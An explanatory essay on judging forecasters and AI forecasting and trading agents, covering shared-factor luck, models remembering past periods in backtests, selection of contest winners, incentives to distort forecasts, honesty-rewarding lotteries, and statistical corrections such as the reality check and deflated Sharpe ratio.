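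The accuracy ranking of two election forecasting methods has reversed once. Forecasts based on polls came closer to the national vote in 2008 and 2012, while forecasts based on the economy and the incumbent's record came closer in 2016 and 2020. Over all four elections, their average errors were almost the same, at 0.9 and 1.0 percentage points.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who works on *The Economist*'s forecasts, objects to scoring forecasts only on the winner. In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), he points out that forecasters also predict the margin, and that some elections, such as those of 1984 and 1996, were never close to a coin flip. He quotes the economist Rajiv Sethi, who expects that someone who used coin flips to bet in prediction markets would lose heavily. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight suggests a harder baseline that predicts each state from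 its previous result. Berry (2024), in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia*, argues that forecasts can be evaluated in reasonable time with several statistical methods, and that those which have survived many elections are probably informative.

Scoring the margin makes it easier to reject a bad forecast. Suppose one forecaster's predictions of a party's vote share typically miss by 2 points, and always predicting a tie typically misses by 4. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the forecaster needs seven elections for a 95% chance of a smaller average squared error than the tie prediction. But if two forecasters typically miss by 2.0 and 2.2 points, the better one needs about 300 elections for the same chance of beating the other. Forecasters who use the same polls make similar errors, which makes the comparison more precise, but even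 with a correlation of 0.9 it takes about 57 elections, or 228 years if elections are held every four years.

This agrees with Gelman, who thinks we can already tell that serious forecasts beat coin flips but accepts that results alone will not show which serious forecast is best. Similarly, an AI developer could test a system on congressional and foreign elections too, and show within a few years that it forecasts many kinds of elections well. Applying that result to presidential elections assumes that the same skill carries over, which Grimmer and colleagues doubt.

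### Old periods and the model's memory

Many past periods are available for testing, but language models' training data covers them. For stocks in 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna named the right direction 75% of the time in Wang's memory test, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For dates after the model's training ended, the rank correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.25, with an interval that includes zero.

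Testing a model only on dates after its training data ends avoids this, but leaves little to test on. Claude Haiku 5.5's training data runs to June 2026, so only about four and a half months of Wang's 2026 period come after it. Paleka and colleagues warn that models sometimes know about events after their stated cutoff. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months or starting from the model's release date, which shortens the test further. *From Knowing to Doing* notes that testing each model only after its own cutoff gives different models different test periods. Only the last of its ten windows came after the cutoff of the model it studied most closely.

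A model's memory of past events is especially harmful when the evaluator is trying to test it on many different outcomes of a shared factor. A lucky bet on the factor eventually fails as the evaluator adds periods, but a model that remembers each crash and election winner can bet the right way every time. Adding old periods then makes its record look more like skill. Hiding company names does less to prevent this than it does to stop the model from using memories of particular stocks.

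Poor results on old periods are easier to interpret than good ones. Li and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4o remembered parts of their test, but the agents still did worse than buying and holding, even though memory should have helped them. Had they done well, it would have been hard to tell whether the cause was skill or memory. Ranking models on old periods is also risky, since one may remember more than another.

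An evaluator can combine tests on old periods with live tests. Old periods can show how an agent behaves when the market falls, and can expose agents that fail even though their training data cover those periods. Live results then provide the evidence of skill, though they accumulate slowly. Testing an older open-weight model also helps, because more time has passed since its training data end. Llama 3.2 3B's training data end in December 2023, which leaves almost three years of dates it cannot have seen, although the results apply to a model that few people would now choose.

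### Simulated markets

A simulated market can provide as many draws of the factor as the evaluator wants. A simple way to build one is to take real prices and reverse the market's part of each return, which turns a rally into a decline but leaves the company's own part unchanged. Suppose a stock has a beta of 1.2 and gains 1.7% on a day when the market gains 1%. The market accounts for 1.2 points and the company for 0.5. In the reversed market, the stock loses 0.7%, which is still 0.5 points better than its beta implies. The agent has to trade the new prices from the beginning, because it may hold more cash when prices fall.

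The reversal also makes the test harder to pass from memory, because a crash in the model's training data now appears as a boom. But the method works only for agents that receive just prices, because real headlines would no longer match the price movements. Reversed prices are also unrealistic in some ways. Real markets tend to fall faster than they rise, and the reversed ones do the opposite.

Simulation is most useful for measuring exposure and behavior, such as how much stock an agent holds after a 20% fall and whether it sells near the bottom. It is much less useful for establishing skill at choosing investments. If the simulated returns are random, no agent can do better than chance, and if they contain an exploitable pattern, it comes from the designers or the old prices they used. An agent that finds the pattern has shown that it can learn such patterns, but they may not exist in next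 year's market.

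## Judging the winner among many entrants

New draws of a shared factor can take years, and in the meantime people judge forecasters and agents by who came first. In a large field, someone will probably have bet the right way on every important factor. Suppose 1,024 entrants bet at random on ten independent factors, each with two equally likely outcomes. Each entrant has a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of getting all ten right, so on average one entrant does. If each factor decides the answers to 50 questions, that entrant gets 500 questions right from ten lucky bets.

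A perfect record would be good evidence of skill if the evaluator had picked that entrant before the contest, because someone guessing would have only a 0.1% chance of getting one. But if all 1,024 entrants guess independently, the chance that at least one gets a perfect record is 63%.

### The best score among entrants without skill

An entrant's *z-score* is its lead over the baseline divided by the standard error of that lead. An entrant without skill has an expected z-score of zero, but the best of 500 such entrants has an expected z-score of about 3 if their scores are independent. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ instead, all the scores share a component that averages zero and doesn't affect the expected best score. The rest of each score varies less than an independent score would, so the expected best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

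| Entrants | Expected best z-score, independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 500 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Correlated entrants have fewer independent chances at an outstanding score through luck, but they are lucky or unlucky together. With a correlation of 0.9, shared luck alone puts nearly the whole field ahead of the baseline in about one season in six.

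The table applies only if the evaluator has the right standard error. In the earlier example of 300 questions in 20 clusters, the naive standard error was 2.3 times too small. An evaluator who used it would typically find the best of 500 independent, unskilled entrants about seven naive standard errors ahead of the baseline.

### Betting to win

A prize for first place also changes how people forecast. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a tournament with five questions and 31 entrants, one of whom knew the true probability distribution behind every answer. That entrant reached the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting those distributions honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two.

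In a simulation with ten yes-or-no questions, honest experts reached the top five less often than equally skilled entrants who took the question closest to 50% and randomly changed their answer to 0% or 100%. Even the unskilled entrants reached the top five more often than the honest experts.

The gain from distorting a single forecast in the simulated five-question tournament mostly disappeared when the tournament had about ten questions. But the simulated questions were independent. When outcomes depend on a shared factor, as in the hidden-coin example, adding questions does not remove the advantage.

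The winner of one forecasting contest described exaggerating some probabilities to improve the chance of coming first. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023) gives the results of the contest, in which 508 people answered 71 yes-or-no questions. Ryan Kupyn, who came first, thought that the others underrated the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. Kupyn therefore gave those questions higher probabilities than each deserved on its own, reasoning that last place was no worse than second. Kupyn expected to do much worse than the average entrant if there was no invasion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, also admitted to being deliberately overconfident.

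Contestants can take their rivals into account more systematically. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes the winner of a 2017 contest on US college basketball, who modeled both the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

A forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a forecaster can gain by moving towards the others' forecasts, however many questions there are. Suppose one forecaster knows that each of 100 independent events has a 60% chance of happening, while a rival says 50% every time. Under the Brier score, the informed forecaster needs at least 56 of the events to happen to win if it reports 60%, but only 53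 if it reports 55%. Reporting 55% raises its chance of winning outright from 82% to 94%, but makes its expected score worse.

### Why the best forecaster may not win

Honest contests can also produce the wrong winner. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 300 contestants answering 100 questions, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner was around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate contestants never won.

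The best contestants give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score. Suppose every event has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster gets a total Brier score of exactly 25 on 100 questions. A contestant who answers 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With 20 such contestants, the chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster is about 96%.

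The paradox depends on some contestants being extremely accurate. When Aldous raised the smallest typical error from zero to 10 or 15 points, better forecasters were again more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous also tried a version closer to a shared bias, in which half the contestants gave probabilities that were too high and half too low. When about as many events happened as the true probabilities implied, a contestant near the top in accuracy usually won. In other runs, some of the biased contestants did better by luck.

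### Whether AI systems gamble

No published study appears to have shown an AI forecaster betting on a shared factor to win a contest. Some evidence suggests that models differ in how much risk they take. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 won 31% of the games when different models played each other, while the more cautious Gemini and Qwen models won 8% and 12%. This was a competitive game, so it is weak evidence of how the models would behave as forecasters.

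A contest can reward gambling even if none of it is deliberate. Paleka and colleagues point out that when evaluators compare many models with different biases, the top one is probably overrated. A developer creates the same problem by testing twenty versions of a system on one season's questions and releasing the one with the highest score.

### Prizes that reward honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that always picks the same winner from the same forecasts and outcomes can give everyone a strict incentive to be honest. They therefore use a lottery. With n entrants, each scored as 1 minus the Brier score, an entrant wins the prize for a single question with probability

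(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others).

These probabilities add up to 1. An entrant's forecast affects only its own score, so the entrant maximizes its chance of winning by maximizing its expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, it does this by reporting the probabilities it believes. If there are several questions, the organizer picks one at random and runs the lottery on it.

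The table applies this to the three student loan forecasts used earlier, with a true probability of 55%.

| Forecast | Chance of the prize if the best score wins | Lottery, event happens | Lottery, event does not happen | Lottery, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 44% | 19% | 32% |
| 30% | 45% | 21% | 46% | 32% |
| 55% (honest) | 0% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The lottery gives the honest forecaster the best chance of winning, whereas it can never win when the prize goes to the best score. The lottery works however strongly the questions depend on one another, but with n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. In a field of 500, even a perfect forecaster wins at most 0.4% of the time.

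Witkowski and colleagues also propose holding a separate lottery for every question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, this almost always picks the most accurate forecaster. It stops being reliable when the questions share a factor. In the hidden-coin example, the committed forecaster has a 51.4% chance of winning each lottery against the calibrated one if the coin lands heads, so over thousands of flips it again takes the prize about half the time. They also prove that no design can reliably find the best forecaster when every event is a copy of the same event.

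Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant competition that has used such lotteries. One reason is that organizers dislike adding randomness. The paper instead proposes scoring each entrant against a combination of the other entrants' forecasts, weighted to fit the outcomes of the other questions. If an event with a 5% chance happens, a forecaster who said 6% gets a bad Brier score but does well when compared with a combined forecast of 4%. On real forecasting data, scores based on the combined forecast predicted performance on new questions better than ordinary scores did.

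However, the method assumes that the questions are independent. If they share one hidden coin and it lands heads, the weights will favor entrants who bet on heads. The combined forecast will then be close to 2/3, and the committed forecaster will get an excellent score. The method reduces the luck specific to each question, but not the luck that comes from the shared factor.

### Correcting for the number of entrants

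Most contests will continue to rank entrants by score, so the evaluator has to correct for selection afterwards. The right correction depends on whether the evaluator wants to identify the skilled entrants, test whether the winner is skilled, or estimate how good the winner is.

To list the skilled entrants, evaluators usually use *false discovery rate control*, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995. It limits the expected share of unskilled entrants on the list to a chosen level q. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each of the m entrants, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is no larger than kq/m. The first k entrants make the list. With 500 entrants and q = 10%, the limits are 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0008 and so on. If the smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0005 and 0.0009, and no later one meets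 its limit, three entrants make the list. A bootstrap needs enough samples to produce p-values this small, which was the difficulty with the 527 ForecastBench entries.

The guarantee holds for independent entrants and for many forms of positive correlation, but it applies only to the average over many contests. If the entrants lean the same way, false discoveries cluster, so the list may contain none in most contests but consist entirely of them in one.

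To test the winner, an evaluator can use the *reality check*, which the economist Halbert White published in 2000:

1. Calculate every entrant's average lead over the baseline and note the largest.
2. Draw a new set of clusters or periods at random, allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every entrant.
3. Subtract each entrant's actual average lead from its average in the new set. This simulates a contest in which nobody has skill.
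4. Record the largest result, then repeat from step 2 several thousand times.

The p-value is the share of simulated contests whose largest lead is at least as big as the real one. Every entrant gets the same draw, so the simulation preserves the correlations between entrants without the evaluator having to estimate them. The best of 500 independent entrants needs a z-score of about 3.7 to be significant at the 5% level, but about 2.5 is enough if every pair of entrants has a correlation of 0.9. Peter Hansen's later refinement divides each lead by its standard error and reduces the influence of very poor entrants.

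### The deflated Sharpe ratio

For trading agents, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed the *deflated Sharpe ratio* in 2014. It starts with the best Sharpe ratio that N independent attempts without skill would be expected to produce:

SR₀ = s × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))].

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across attempts, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. If the best agent has a Sharpe ratio of SR over T periods, then

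deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1) × SR²/4)].

All the Sharpe ratios in the formula are per period. The skewness g₃ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. The kurtosis g₄ is 3 for a bell curve and higher if extreme returns are more common than that. The result is one minus a p-value, so it must exceed 0.95 for significance at the 5% level.

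Suppose the best of 100 agents has a yearly Sharpe ratio of 3.0 over 252 trading days, or 0.189 per day. The agents' yearly ratios have a standard deviation of 1, and the winner's returns have a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 8. Luck alone would produce a best yearly ratio of about 2.5 on average. The deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.66, whereas the same calculation with SR₀ set to zero gives 0.996. With only ten agents, the deflated Sharpe ratio would be 0.90.

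The number of attempts has to include every version the developer tried. A developer that tests 200 prompts and publishes one has made 200 attempts, or fewer if some of the prompts are similar. The evaluator should also remove factor exposures before calculating the ratios, so that gains from a rising market do not count as skill.

### Shrinking the winner's score

The best estimate of a winner's skill is usually closer to the average than its score:

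estimated skill = average score + B × (winner's score − average score),

where B is the variance of true skill among the entrants divided by the variance of their scores. The evaluator can estimate the variance of skill by subtracting the squared standard error of a score from the variance of the scores.

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a standard error of 4. The variance of skill is then 25 − 16 = 9, so B, skill's share of the variance in scores, is 9/25, or 0.36. A winner 15 points above average has an estimated skill of 5.4 points above average. If the evaluator ignored the shared factors and used a standard error of 2, B would be 0.84 and the estimate would be 12.6 points, most of which would come from differences in exposure to those factors.

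Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that five of the top 15 entrants in the 2022 contest returned the next year and averaged the 88th percentile. On a bell curve, that is about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.3 for the top 15 of 508. They kept about half their lead, although five volunteers are too few for a precise estimate.

The Good Judgment Project, a research tournament, got more encouraging results. It selected its superforecasters by rank at the end of a season with over 100 questions, taking roughly the top 2% (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*). According to research that Aldous quotes, they stayed highly accurate for two more years, but the organizers had also put them into elite teams, which may have helped.

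### What Fama and French found about mutual funds

Investors choosing among thousands of mutual funds face the same problem, since some funds will have excellent records by chance. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) compared the best US stock funds with the best funds in simulations where no fund had skill. They used monthly returns from January 1984 to September 2006, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Luck vs. Skill in Mutual Fund Alpha Estimates* (2009).

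They estimated each fund's alpha with a time-series regression, then subtracted it from every monthly return. This gave each fund a true alpha of zero but left its exposures and fluctuations unchanged. They drew months at random, with repeats, to make a new history of the same length, and estimated all the alphas again. After 10,000 simulations, they compared the real funds with the simulated ones at each rank. They ranked funds by alpha divided by its standard error because a short or volatile record can easily produce a large alpha.

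Suppose the fund at the 99th percentile had an alpha of 2.5 standard errors. If the fund at that rank did at least as well in 40% of simulations, luck alone could explain the result. Fama and French found that few funds had enough skill to cover their costs. When they added expenses back to the returns, some funds at the very top seemed to have skill, and some at the very bottom did worse than bad luck could explain.

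Fama and French's simulation draws whole months, keeping all the funds' unexplained returns for a month together, as Cochrane explains in teaching notes on the study. If many funds own chip makers and those shares jump in March 2000, drawing that month gives all of those funds the gain. Drawing months separately for each fund would scatter these gains and make the funds look independent.

Suppose 100 funds have no skill and their unexplained returns have a correlation of 0.5. If the evaluator resamples each fund separately, the alpha of the fund at the 90th percentile will exceed 1.6 standard errors in only 5% of simulations. If the evaluator resamples whole months, keeping all the funds' returns for a month together, that 5% threshold rises to about 2.1. An observed value of 1.8 would therefore look like skill under the first method but could easily be shared luck. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues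 (2017) found a similar difference for British funds. Before fees, 5% of managers beat the luck distribution when the simulation ignored correlations between funds, but none did when it preserved them.

An evaluator can apply the method to AI agents by resampling whole days and using the same days for every agent. If a factor tends to keep its direction for weeks, blocks of several weeks are better than single days. Resampling cannot produce a kind of market that never occurred during the test.

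The method can also miss skill. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, a later paper with almost the same title, finds that some of the method's simulated histories contain too few months for short-lived funds. With so few months, these funds can get extreme simulated results by chance, which makes the real winners look less unusual than they are.

### When similar models win together

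When several models from different companies beat the baseline, how far their results confirm one another depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Spiro found error correlations of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average of 0.77. By the formula for equal clusters, that average makes the three models equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models.

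Much of the correlation between two forecasters' errors can come from the outcome they share. If two forecasters give 40% or 60% at random to events that have a 50% chance, their errors have a correlation of 0.96 even though their mistakes are unrelated. Spiro's conclusion that the models act as a single oracle with some noise is therefore too strong. Spiro's published scores and correlations also imply that the forecasts of GPT-4o and Claude, the most similar pair, typically differed by about 24 percentage points.

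When judging a group of winners, the relevant correlation is between their leads over the baseline. If ten models without skill have independent leads, the chance that all ten beat the baseline is about 1 in 1,000. If their forecasts all share the same lean, the chance is about one in two. With a correlation of 0.8 between their leads, ten models provide only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones, so their joint success is hardly better evidence than one model's.

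Models' forecasts can lean the same way because the models learned from similar text, read the same news or run on the same underlying model. The four Google DeepMind models that ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench in March 2026 should not count as four separate successes. Success in another season, or by a system that leans the other way, would be better evidence of skill.

### The $35 account on Kalshi

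In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported a claim by a founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That would be about a 57,000-fold gain, which the post rounds up to 100,000. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, believes the founder, but the post shows no trading record.

If this was the company's only account, luck alone probably doesn't explain the result. When prices are fair, no betting strategy can raise an account's expected value, so the chance of turning $35 into $2 million is at most 35/2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. This limit holds even if all the bets depend on one factor. The chance of even one such success would be below 0.2% if a hundred AI companies had each tried once, but luck could produce up to about 17 successes on average if a million people had tried.

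A moderate edge could produce such a gain. Suppose an agent makes even-money bets one after another, staking 10% of its account each time and winning 55% of them. Ignoring fees, it would typically need about 2,200 bets, or ten a day, to multiply its money 57,000 times. An agent that staked 8% and won 54% would typically have about $39,000 after as many bets, but $1.6 million if its luck were one standard deviation above average. The most successful of several skilled traders will therefore also look more skilled than it is.

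To judge the claim, an evaluator would need to know the following.

| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Complete account statements, including deposits | Later deposits would make the true gain smaller |
| Every account and version tried, including failures | Each one was another chance to be lucky |
| Profit from each underlying event | Hundreds of trades may depend on a few elections or one market trend |
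| The source of each profit | Quick reactions to news, or price differences between exchanges, can earn money without better forecasts |
| Decisions that people made or changed | Some of the skill may not belong to the AI |
| Results after July 2026, under rules fixed beforehand | These would be free of the selection that brought the account to attention |

Even if the AI has real skill, it might not earn as much again. The founder told Alexander that it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and that similar systems were now competing for the rest.

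Preseen's results in public contests are easier to check. Its bot came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, and was 40th partway through the summer cup. It also won a Metaculus contest on financial questions, ahead of every human entrant. These results suggest that the bot is skilled but that its rank still depends heavily on luck. They don't show how the company made its money on Kalshi.
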